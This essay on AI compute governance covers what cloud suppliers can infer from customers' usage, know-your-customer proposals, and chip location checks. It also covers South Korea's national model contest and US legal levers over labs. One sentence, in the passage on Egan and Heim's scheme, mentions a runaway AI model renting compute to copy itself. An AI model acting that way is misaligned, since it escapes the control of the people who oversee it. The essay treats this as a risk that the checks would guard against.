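Even under a false name, a customer can hardly hide how many chips it rents, because the supplier owns them and charges for their time. The supplier also knows how the chips are connected, and a customer that asks for tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network probably plans to train a large model.

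Power and network readings can show a supplier whether a lab is training a model or serving one to customers. In a large training run, the chips stay about equally busy for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. Chips serving customers send and receive traffic all day. If a long run stops and many small jobs follow, the lab may be testing a finished model, which would give the supplier a hint about the release date. Suppliers told the paper's researchers in interviews that they often already collect such readings to keep their clusters running properly.

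Software can do some of this sorting. Classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But researchers mostly ran the jobs for such studies themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs are more varied. A 5% error rate is also high for this purpose, because a cloud that checked 1,000 harmless jobs a year would wrongly flag about 50.

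The tests also assumed that customers weren't hiding anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Disguising the work would probably slow it down, which is some deterrent. Power readings alone are even weaker evidence, since a climate simulation can look much like a training run, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

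The weights are the most valuable thing a supplier holds. A lab can encrypt them on the supplier's disks, but the chips normally need them decrypted to run the model, and whoever controls the underlying software could in principle copy them from memory. Cloud providers promise not to look at customers' data unless the customer agrees, the cluster needs repair or the law compels them, and they typically log which employees had access. A supplier that broke this promise could steal the model and run it to find out how it behaves.

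### Estimating the size of a training run

A supplier can estimate the compute in a training run by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Suppose a lab trains on 50,000 chips for 60 days, which is 5,184,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second, about that of an Nvidia H100 in a number format commonly used for training, and utilisation is 40%:

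50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

This is just above 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked order.

The supplier knows the number of chips and the hours from its bills, and the peak speed from the specification, but it has to guess the utilisation unless it reads counters on the chips. At 30% utilisation the total would be 7.8 × 10^25 operations and at 50% it would be 1.3 × 10^26, so the supplier might not know whether the lab had crossed the threshold. It can be sure that the chips did no more than 2.6 × 10^26 operations at that precision, which is their total at full speed, whatever the lab used them for.

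Published estimates can also be quite inaccurate. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, they would do about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, and would pass the 10^26 threshold in 57 days.

A lab that wanted to avoid attention could train on one cloud for 30 days and finish on another. Each provider would then see about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold of 10^26. The paper proposes that suppliers also look at the rate of use. Either provider could then see that its customer's cluster would pass the threshold within 60 days, and could ask what it was for.

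Even an accurate estimate of training compute is a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it used to be. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if the model does much more computation for each answer. A supplier watching only for large training runs would miss the model trained with less compute.

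### Customer checks and the four roles for suppliers

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious ones. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed the same duty for American cloud providers. Their immediate worry was that a Chinese company could legally rent the chips that export rules stopped it from buying.

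Under the proposed scheme, the government would set a threshold in total computing operations, which cloud providers can calculate from the chip-hours they already bill. Providers would have to verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report any customer that matches a high-risk profile written by the government. The government could also order a provider to refuse a customer. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and regularly revise the threshold as algorithms improve.

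Egan and Heim preferred this to banning Chinese customers. A cloud provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while the United States permanently loses control of a chip once it is exported. They expected a ban to lose American cloud providers business and push Chinese companies towards their own hardware. They also noted that checking for a real legal entity behind each account would make it harder for a runaway AI model to rent compute and copy itself.

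*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim also co-wrote, extended the idea in 2024 and gave suppliers four roles:

- A securer protects the lab's weights, algorithms and data from theft. The paper judged that good commercial security would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not hackers backed by a state.
- A record keeper stores data on who used how much compute, and hands them to officials when the law requires it. Suppliers already do most of this for billing.
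- A verifier actively checks what customers report. If a lab says that it trained several small models, the supplier can check whether its chips worked in separate groups.
- An enforcer limits or withdraws compute. It can slow a customer down or stop a single job as well as close the account, but it can't single out a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

The paper separates the last two roles, checking a lab's compliance and enforcing the rules. A government might order a supplier to cut off a lab because of something the government's intelligence services found, or it might fine a lab for a breach that a supplier found without restricting the lab's compute.

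It also proposes applying the rules to companies that supply their own labs, so Google couldn't exempt DeepMind's compute by calling it internal. But Google would then verify both its own lab and Anthropic, so someone would have to check Google.

### What became of the American rules

Biden's order of October 2023 adopted parts of these ideas. It required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations. Owners of clusters with fast networking and a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s, had to report that the clusters existed and where they were.

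In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules that would have made cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including small ones. Critics thought this would be bad for privacy and not much use against hackers. The identity checks didn't cover American customers. American labs had to report their own large training runs, and the order gave suppliers no part in checking those reports.

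The Commerce Department had not finished the rules to implement President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI when President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The reporting duties ended before anyone learned whether suppliers could catch a customer who lied.

The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a possible systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on compute figures from developers, and that none of the three had an independent technical means of checking them.

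American suppliers still have to identify some of their customers to comply with export controls. For example, a data-centre operator can't follow the November 2026 rules on renting compute to Chinese companies without finding out which customers are Chinese. But these rules are about China and don't bring back the reports on large training runs in America.

The compute thresholds in all these rules also don't cover inference. Ansari thinks cloud providers could check customers at that stage too, but nobody has worked out how. A training customer is one large company with a contract for months, while a popular model receives a great many small requests, many from other software. Monitoring individual requests would also reveal much more about private people than counting a lab's chips does.

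### Checking where chips are

Export rules depend on chips staying where the buyer says they are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would have the US government require checks of their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the bill: inspecting the building, accepting a statement from the company, or having the chip respond to a signal.

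The signal method relies on the speed of light:

maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server within 5 milliseconds, it can't be more than 750 kilometres away. A chip 2,500 kilometres away would need at least 17 milliseconds, however good its connection. The owner can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

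A smuggler could cheat a chip's location check by stealing the secret key that proves the chip's identity and using it on another machine in the expected location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this the main security issue. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if the owners let them in.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia didn't comment, so the only evidence is his account of the conversation.

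Congress may act anyway. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last one needed to attach them, though Congress still has to pass the whole package. In this version, the Commerce Department would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, so chips may never have to respond to signals.

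On 30 November, without waiting for a legal requirement, Nvidia announced that GPU clouds outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. A lab that splits its work among several of these clouds to limit what each provider can learn would then have Nvidia's software running on all of them. How much Nvidia would learn about individual tenants depends on what the software reports.

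### Counting operations inside the chip

A cloud provider's records cover only the computing done on its own cloud, and a lab that owns its chips may have no outside supplier monitoring it. Several researchers have therefore proposed building usage meters into the chips.

Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and memory use. Engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A more ambitious design by the researcher James Petrie would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would account for at most half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and parts of the chip would stop when the allowance ran out.

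Petrie and colleagues also proposed putting a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it would monitor everything going in and out. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip metering as needing research, and cited an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that it would be another four years before enough chips had it.

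Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler way to show that a data centre is not doing a large training run. Technicians would connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in training. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code. This too is a proposal, and it would work less well if labs learn to train with less communication between chips.

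### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network. Confidential computing also protects it while it is being processed. The processor keeps a closed area, called a trusted execution environment, which the cloud company's own software can't read. The lab first gets a signed statement from the processor identifying the code inside that area, and sends the key to its weights only if the code is what it expects. The weights stay encrypted everywhere else.

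Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from AMD and Intel have this feature, and clouds increasingly offer it. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state. The lab also has to trust the chip's designer, because the signature is only as reliable as the designer's security. Labs that all use Nvidia chips therefore shift some of their trust from several clouds to one company.

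Confidential computing hides the weights, but the supplier still knows who the customer is, how many chips it rents, how long they run, how much power they draw and how much data crosses the network. The supplier could make the same estimate of 10^26 operations, perhaps with a less accurate guess at utilisation, and could still switch the machines off.

The same technique could help a regulator, because in principle it would let a lab prove that it ran a certain safety test, or didn't train on a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. That would fill the largest gap in what suppliers can check today. *Governing Through the Cloud* noted in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated such proofs in everyday use.

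### When rivals share a supplier

Suppose labs A and B rent from the same cloud provider, which also has its own lab. In May, A reserves 50,000 closely linked chips for 60 days. The provider can work out from the reservation, without reading A's files, that A is probably training a model with about 10^26 operations and will finish in July. It could then bring forward its own lab's next release, or offer B extra chips in June.

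Microsoft is in a similar position, since it rents compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic and develops its own AI products. Google will be too if OpenAI buys TPUs as planned, although a company that only sells chips sees less of a customer's work than one that also runs them.

Some of this information eventually becomes public. Kahn reports from Anthropic's prospectus that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Investors learned these six-month totals in October, while a supplier could estimate the split between research and serving on its own machines every week.

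Anthropic has warned investors that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business, including its compute needs. According to Forlini, Anthropic says in its prospectus that this knowledge "could inform their competitive strategies", but doesn't accuse the suppliers of having used it that way.

Someone who funds several labs risks having them all converge on one approach. A funder might pay four labs to try four approaches. If the other three learn that the largest is putting all its chips into one enormous run, they may decide they have to do the same, and the funder ends up paying for one approach four times.

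A funder that pays a lab's cloud bill can also monitor the lab's work. It can ask the supplier for usage reports, which will reveal failed runs and side projects that the lab would rather not discuss yet. Funders have good reason to check how labs spend their money, but a lab that knows its funder is monitoring its computing use may avoid work the funder dislikes, including work that might show the funder's favourite approach to be unsafe.

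The same visibility is useful for safety. If one supplier serves every lab, a lab can't hide a large run by splitting it between clouds. The supplier could also confirm that rival labs are keeping a promise not to start runs above a certain size, and a lab is much more likely to hold back if it is sure the others are too.

Several suppliers could do this only by combining their records. Cloud providers compete with one another, so sharing customer data might break competition law, and Egan and Heim asked the US government to explain what the law allows. Sending the records to a government office would keep each provider from seeing the others' customer data, but the office would then know every lab's plans.

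### Limits on what suppliers may do with the information

Suppliers' promise not to look at customers' data covers code, data and weights much better than it covers usage records. Suppliers already use those records for billing, marketing and planning, and give some of them to governments in response to enforceable requests. Data-protection law does little to help labs, because rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect people and put fewer limits on data about companies.

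A lab could sue under trade-secret or competition law if a supplier passed the lab's plans to a rival team. The lab would first have to find out about the disclosure, and then show that the rival team acted on the information. That would be hard to prove, because a company that brings a launch forward by a month can always give another reason.

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In the study, which imposed no restrictions, they warned that such deals can give cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that others don't have.

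A large lab can ask for better terms, such as a ban on showing its usage to the supplier's own AI researchers, but it would still rely on the supplier to enforce this on its own staff. Anthropic is also planning data centres in which it will lease the machines for its own use, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Forlini reports that outside partners will manage the buildings. These partners will be able to see how much power the machines draw and when, but they need not be companies that sell competing models.

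## Government supercomputers and subsidised chips shared by several labs

In a public compute programme, one government can both fund several labs and supply their compute. A lab that depends on state grants and state chips can lose both through a single decision, whereas a private lab that falls out with either an investor or a cloud company still has the other.

Most of these programmes give fairly small amounts of computing time to universities and start-ups. South Korea's is much more ambitious. Since 2025 its science ministry has supported several companies in building competing national AI models, rented chips for most of them and eliminated the weakest in successive rounds. The programme is probably the closest thing so far to a group of AI labs working under one funder that also supplies their compute.

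### From the call for proposals to renewal or removal

Officials publish a call that sets out who can apply and what they have to build. Reviewers score the proposals, and the winners get either a fixed number of chips for some months or a budget of GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). During the work, users send progress reports and the operator logs how much time they have used. At the end, officials renew the award, reduce it or give the chips to somebody else.

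Officials can help or hurt a lab at any of these steps without breaking a rule, starting with the conditions for entry. The internet company Kakao applied to the South Korean programme in 2025 and lost. Digital Today's *govt launches repechage for sovereign ai foundation model project after first review* reports a view in the industry that Kakao's partnership with OpenAI didn't fit the government's wish for AI free of foreign control. If companies believe this is why Kakao lost, they have a reason to choose partners that please the ministry, even if they are wrong about the cause.

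The renewal rule matters just as much. The same ministry funds two teams that build medical and biological models, and it renews any team that scores at least 70 points. Digital Today reported that both scored above 80 and continued. The national model contest has fewer places each round, so a team can do well and still lose its chips if its rivals score higher.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

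The ministry chose five of 15 consortia in August 2025. It planned to evaluate the five every six months and cut them to four, then three, then two by 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive*. Their models were supposed to reach 95% of the performance of the world's best. Teams could apply for chips, data and help with salaries. The ministry budgeted 31 billion won to rent 1,000 GPUs for one team in the second half of 2025.

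Two of the contestants, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, were also the suppliers. They leased GPUs to the project, and in return had to wait until the second half of 2026 before they could receive state chips themselves. The other three teams therefore depended on machines that their rivals owned. SK Telecom and Naver could have learned a good deal about their competitors' progress from the machines' usage records.

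Several state agencies administer the programme. ETRI, a state research institute in NC AI's consortium, got its GPUs through the National IT Industry Promotion Agency and its data from the National Information Society Agency. The National Information Society Agency also ran a test worth 15 of the 100 points in the second round, so it both supplied data to the teams and helped judge them.

| Team leader | Joined | January 2026 | August 2026 | Other compute |
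|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | August 2025 | Continued, in first place | Continued | Backing of a large industrial group |
| SK Telecom | August 2025 | Continued | Continued | Its own cluster of more than 1,000 Nvidia B200s |
| Upstage | August 2025 | Continued | Continued | A start-up that would have to rent |
| Naver Cloud | August 2025 | Removed | – | Its own cloud |
| NC AI | August 2025 | Removed | – | Short of GPUs, according to its chief executive |
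| Motif Technologies | February 2026 | – | Removed | A start-up that would have to rent |

On 15 January 2026 the ministry removed two teams, although it had planned to remove only one. NC AI missed a benchmark threshold. Naver Cloud failed the originality rule, which required each team to design and train its own model. It had used unchanged weights from an existing open model for its video and audio encoders, which convert video and sound into a form the model can use. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that encoders were a minor part of the system. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the ministry said this explanation came too late to count.

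Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the guidelines and briefings had explained the rule used to remove Naver, and that the company had never asked about it. But he also promised more detailed standards for the next round, with scores based on how much of the training a team had done itself.

The ministry then opened an unplanned extra call. Any company could apply, including the two it had just removed, and the newcomer would get the same number of GPUs as the three surviving teams, for the same length of time. Those teams started at once, because the leased chips would otherwise have stood idle. Only two consortia applied, led by the start-ups Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs, according to Digital Today's *additional call for dokpamoh project receives applications*. The ministry chose Motif.

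### How the best benchmark score came last

Six months later, Motif's model was the strongest in the contest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure that combines several tests of ability. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, but the ministry removed Motif from the contest on 18 August.

The ministry published the average score in each category but no company's total. Han and Kim (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, obtained Motif's scores. "Dokpamo" is the contest's Korean nickname.

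| | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 27.1 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 14.1 |
| Total | 100 | 68.9 | 65.8 |

These figures give the other three teams an average of about 69.9, roughly four points more than Motif. The index counted for 25 points, and the ministry divided each score by four, which cut Motif's 16-point lead over LG to 4.

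Different weights might have saved Motif. Bringing it up to the average would have taken more than a small change, to about 60 points for benchmarks, 25 for experts and 15 for users. But Motif only had to beat one rival, and without the other teams' totals, nobody outside the ministry can work out how large a change that would have taken.

The ministry reasonably cared about more than benchmarks, since it wanted models that companies and public offices would use. Ryu said Motif's model was weaker in this respect. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, quoted in *How should the third evaluation work?* (Seo, 2026), warned that giving the index more weight would direct the national budget toward scoring well on a foreign leaderboard. But he also wanted usability measured with reproducible figures, such as response time and running cost, rather than by a vote based on impressions.

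Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. On 27 August, Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the ministry had 15 days to decide. By 7 September, Motif had said it would not take part in the third round.

### What compute the removed teams kept

The ministry offered Motif no chips after removing it. Ryu said that Motif could apply to other government programmes like anyone else, and that special measures for one company would be inappropriate (*120 billion won of GPU support for three "national AI" teams* (Ahn, 2026)). Each of the three remaining teams was to get about 1,000 B200s for the rest of the year, up from about 768 in the first half.

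The ministry put six months' rent for 1,000 B200s at about 40 billion won, or roughly 9,100 won ($6.80) per GPU-hour. Upstage's model for the second round took about 2 million GPU-hours to train, according to its technical description, *Solar Open2 250B*. At the ministry's price, a start-up going on alone would pay about 18 billion won ($13.5 million) to rent that much computing time, not counting experiments. A start-up with willing investors could raise that sum, but it would still need to find enough chips to rent. Motif is trying, and has said it is aiming for the world's top five with its next model.

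Naver Cloud lost much less because it had its own cloud and wasn't using the state's chips when the ministry removed it from the contest. It mainly lost its claim to receive some of them later. If its lease ran as planned, it was still renting out chips for the contest for several months afterwards.

NC AI was in a weaker position. Its chief executive told staff that they had worked for months with unbalanced GPU supplies and limited infrastructure. In July the company won another government project, worth 49.4 billion won, to develop AI agents, and in September the government chose Naver for one on secure AI. *After Dokpamo* (Nam Hyuk-woo, 2026) cites these awards as evidence that removal from the contest did not end either company's prospects. That is fair, but both companies recovered partly through further projects from the same government.

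After the first round, removed teams had ten days to object. SpaceX, by comparison, has to give Anthropic 90 days' notice. The Korean teams knew roughly when each evaluation would come, so a careful team could look for other chips beforehand. But the ministry removed two teams after announcing that it would remove one, which was harder to prepare for.

### A second project with ten times the chips

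It was also unclear what the winners would get. In August the ministry said it was considering a complete overhaul, and in September it was still reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation. It eventually kept the contest. Two finalists should emerge in February 2027, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. In late November the ministry had not confirmed whether it would hide the companies' names from the reviewers.

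Each finalist can have 1,000 GPUs through 2027 or join a much larger "frontier AI" project. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports a plan to invest 4.7 trillion won in the larger project, mostly for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs, with private investors matching the money. Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that he had first meant to give this project to the contest's two winners. Giving each winner more than 10,000 chips, up from about 1,000, would have looked like favouritism, so he chose to hold a new call and buy shares instead of giving grants. An opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, still feared that a favoured group would get a monopoly, and complained that he couldn't get the planning documents. Bae replied that some of the planning meetings had no minutes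 (*Bae Kyung-hoon: frontier AI is not a presidential order* (Seo, 2026)).

The change gives the public a share of any profits. It also makes the state an owner of the lab as well as its funder and chip supplier, and an owner is likely to find it harder to judge the lab's work impartially.

The contestants told the ministry that competing at the frontier would take something like the new project. They have a point, since the contest's 3,000 B200s do about as much work as 7,000 H100s, roughly 0.6% of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. But if the ministry allocates all 10,000 new chips to one company, South Korea may get a better model but have fewer independent teams. A company removed from that project would also struggle to find 10,000 of the newest chips elsewhere.

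### Programmes in other countries

No other large public programme runs a knockout contest like South Korea's. Most share computing resources among users who wait their turn and seldom compete to build the same thing.

| Programme | Size | Who owns and runs the chips | Who can use them | Who can stop an award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's national model contest | About 1,000 B200s for each of three teams | Private companies, which lease them to the project | The chosen consortia | The science ministry |
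| IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 AI chips by late 2025 | Private cloud companies | Indian start-ups, universities, students and public bodies | The mission, by ending the subsidy |
| US National AI Research Resource (pilot) | Several hundred projects since 2024, on many machines | Universities, federal laboratories and companies | American researchers and teachers, and some small firms | The National Science Foundation or the owner of the machine |
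| US Genesis Mission | Includes a planned machine with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs | Energy Department laboratories and their industrial partners | Federal scientists and approved partners | The Energy Department |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol, plus a smaller machine in Cambridge | The two universities, with government money | British researchers and smaller companies | The government and its research funding agency |
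| EU AI Factories | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 | EuroHPC, a joint European body, and the host centres | European start-ups, smaller companies and researchers | EuroHPC or the host centre |

The conditions vary with each programme's purpose. South Korea requires original training and encourages teams to release their results openly. The American pilot mainly supports open research and teaching. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, links federal computers and scientific data for research in fields such as energy and materials. The order calls for vetting users and protecting sensitive data, so the Energy Department has grounds to exclude someone for security reasons it may be unable to explain publicly.

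Few of these awards are large enough for a lab to depend on them for a frontier model. The EU's entry-level award for companies is up to 5,000 GPU-hours. A Korean team with 768 GPUs would use that up in six and a half hours, ignoring differences between chips. The next level goes up to 50,000 GPU-hours, which would last the same team less than three days. Upstage's training run would have occupied the whole Bristol machine for at least 15 days.

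India comes closest to South Korea in ambition. It let the start-up Sarvam AI use 4,096 H100s for six months in 2025 to build an Indian model, and later chose other teams too. It also pays up to 40% of ordinary users' bills from private cloud companies. If the mission withdrew a 40% subsidy, the effect would be much milder than Motif's removal, because the customer could keep renting the same machines from the same company at a price two thirds higher.

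A British or American university group that lost access would usually have to stop or apply elsewhere, because few can afford commercial rates. A start-up on a European machine could move its software to a commercial cloud fairly easily, but it would then have to pay for computing time. The companies that work with the Genesis Mission mostly have chips or cloud contracts already, so their main loss would be access to federal data and scientists rather than compute.

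### The private companies behind public compute

A lab that joins a public programme to get away from the big suppliers may still depend on them indirectly. The Korean chips come from Nvidia, and two contestants leased them to the state. The Indian programme rents from private clouds. The American research pilot received pledges of $30 million in support from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft, both of which also supply the commercial labs. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in the Energy Department's planned 100,000-GPU machine.

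In these cases, users depend on the same government for the award and on the same company that owns or makes the machine, and either can stop their work. If the companies leasing chips for South Korea's contest stopped supplying them, every team that relied on those chips would have to stop at the same time, regardless of its score.

Britain and the EU bought their large machines, so no cloud company can cut off access to them. EuroHPC also uses AMD chips in one of its largest computers and Nvidia chips in another, which makes it less dependent on either designer. But TSMC makes both chips, and it also made parts of the Intel processors in the Cambridge machine. Upstage is working with the Korean designer FuriosaAI on domestic AI hardware, but TSMC manufactures FuriosaAI's chip too.

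### Whether public compute adds independent labs

Supporters argue that having several labs share a supplier is better than having only the one or two that could afford to operate without it. When Ryu defended the extra call in January, he called GPUs "a limited national resource" and said the aim was to let as many companies as possible use them to build their skills (Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026)).

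The argument depends on who uses the public chips. Take a country with two labs that pay for their own compute, each with a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. The chance of losing both is 1%. Now the government adds three start-ups that rely entirely on its programme. Suppose the programme is quite fragile, with a 30% chance of ending, and each start-up also has its own 10% chance of stopping. The chance of losing all five is

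0.1² × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1³) ≈ 0.3%

So even an unreliable public programme makes the group safer. But if the two older labs replace their own compute with the free public chips, the chance of losing all five rises to about 30%. A programme makes the group more independent when it brings in labs that couldn't otherwise compete, but less so if labs that could have paid for their own compute come to depend on it.

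By that standard, the first year of South Korea's contest was well designed, perhaps by accident. SK Telecom and Naver had to use their own chips, while teams without a cloud received state chips. From the second half of 2026, SK Telecom could receive state chips too, but this does not harm the contest's independence as long as the company keeps its own cluster running.

Motif is the best evidence that public compute can help more companies enter the field. It failed to get into the contest in 2025, joined in February 2026 and had the highest-scoring Korean model by August. Sarvam, which released models trained from scratch in February 2026, is a similar case in India. But nobody knows how either company would have done without state chips, and Motif had kept going without them for six months after its first rejection. The extra call offered the winner as many GPUs as the other teams had,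 but drew only two applicants, which suggests that chips were not the only thing stopping other companies. They would also have needed researchers, data and a willingness to risk losing publicly. Ryu later admitted that the contest had stigmatised the companies it eliminated.

Motif's next model will be a better test, because it will show whether a team brought in by public compute can survive without it. Ahn Kwang-seop of Sejong University, another academic in Seo's article, said much the same: the removed teams' next six months would test the government's promise to support the whole field.

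Smaller groups may also need protection from larger ones in a shared programme. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the Korean government to publish early the criteria it will use to divide GPUs, and to set some aside for small firms and universities (*Government pours 9.4 trillion won into AI* (Kim, 2026)). Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, and a fixed share would prevent a minister from quietly moving every chip to one favoured company.

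A government could use the same power for safety, by refusing to renew a team's chips until the team passed certain tests. It would need no new law, because the team agreed to evaluation when it applied. The Korean reviewers already gave LG credit for reliability and risk management. But a ministry could disguise a political choice as an expert score, and a losing team would have little chance of proving it while the ministry kept the total scores secret.

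Withdrawing government compute would also be most effective against the labs with the least compute of their own. Losing 1,000 GPUs would affect Upstage immediately, whereas Naver Cloud kept working on the machines it already had after it was removed from the government programme.

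## How a government can act on labs through private suppliers

A government that owns no AI chips can still affect labs' compute by giving orders to the companies that do. Every large American cloud company wants something from the US government, such as export licences or military contracts. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared the Pentagon's main cloud contract since 2022.

In March 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic from military supply chains, and in June it restricted foreign access to the company's top models. Anthropic kept its compute both times, though for about five weeks the Pentagon claimed a power that could have taken much of it away.

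### The legal routes

| Route | Legal basis | Who has to comply | How fast it acts | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain exclusion from defence systems | Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code | Pentagon contractors working on national security systems | Once the defence secretary makes a written finding and notifies Congress | Ordinary federal courts |
| Broader supply-chain exclusion | Section 4713 of title 41 | Contractors working for the agency that makes the finding | After notice to the company, or at once if the agency claims urgency | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
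| Export controls, including chip licences | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Anyone who sends controlled goods or technology abroad or shares them with foreign nationals | Within hours | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | Anyone under American jurisdiction who deals with the foreign target | As soon as the president signs an order | Courts, and Congress can end the emergency |
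| Informal pressure | None | Nobody | As fast as a phone call | Courts, if the target can prove coercion |

The Defense Production Act, which can put the government's orders ahead of a lab's, is a further route.

Procurement is the most flexible way for a government to act on labs through their suppliers. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the federal government may choose its suppliers and set its terms much as a private buyer does. The Pentagon could therefore make a cloud contract depend on how the provider checks its AI customers, and a provider that objected to the condition could decline the contract.

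Export controls are quicker because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company. It did this in April 2025, when it told Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the law companies use to challenge federal agencies, so a company mostly has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers under the statute.

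Licences also give officials something to bargain with. In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. The deal may well have been illegal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Nvidia and AMD were the companies best placed to challenge it and they wanted the licences.

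Emergency economic powers apply only to foreign targets. In 2020 Trump used them to try to bar American companies from hosting two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat, or offering them in app stores, but federal judges blocked the bans. In 2024 Congress passed a law aimed at the same suppliers, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user for companies that kept TikTok running. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and TikTok went offline the next evening. It returned within a day, after Trump promised not to enforce the law.

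The emergency act is hard to apply to an American lab that uses American chips, unless officials can point to a foreign investor or customer. An older law, section 706 of the Communications Act, lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" once he proclaims a threat of war, but it is unclear whether that covers a data centre.

The law does not limit who a government can target with informal pressure, and such pressure is hard to trace. WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. Senator Joe Lieberman's staff contacted Amazon, which was hosting WikiLeaks, on 30 November, and Amazon stopped hosting it the next day. Amazon denied that the contact was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms, which may be true.

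### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026) sets out most of the undisputed facts of the Anthropic dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

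On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

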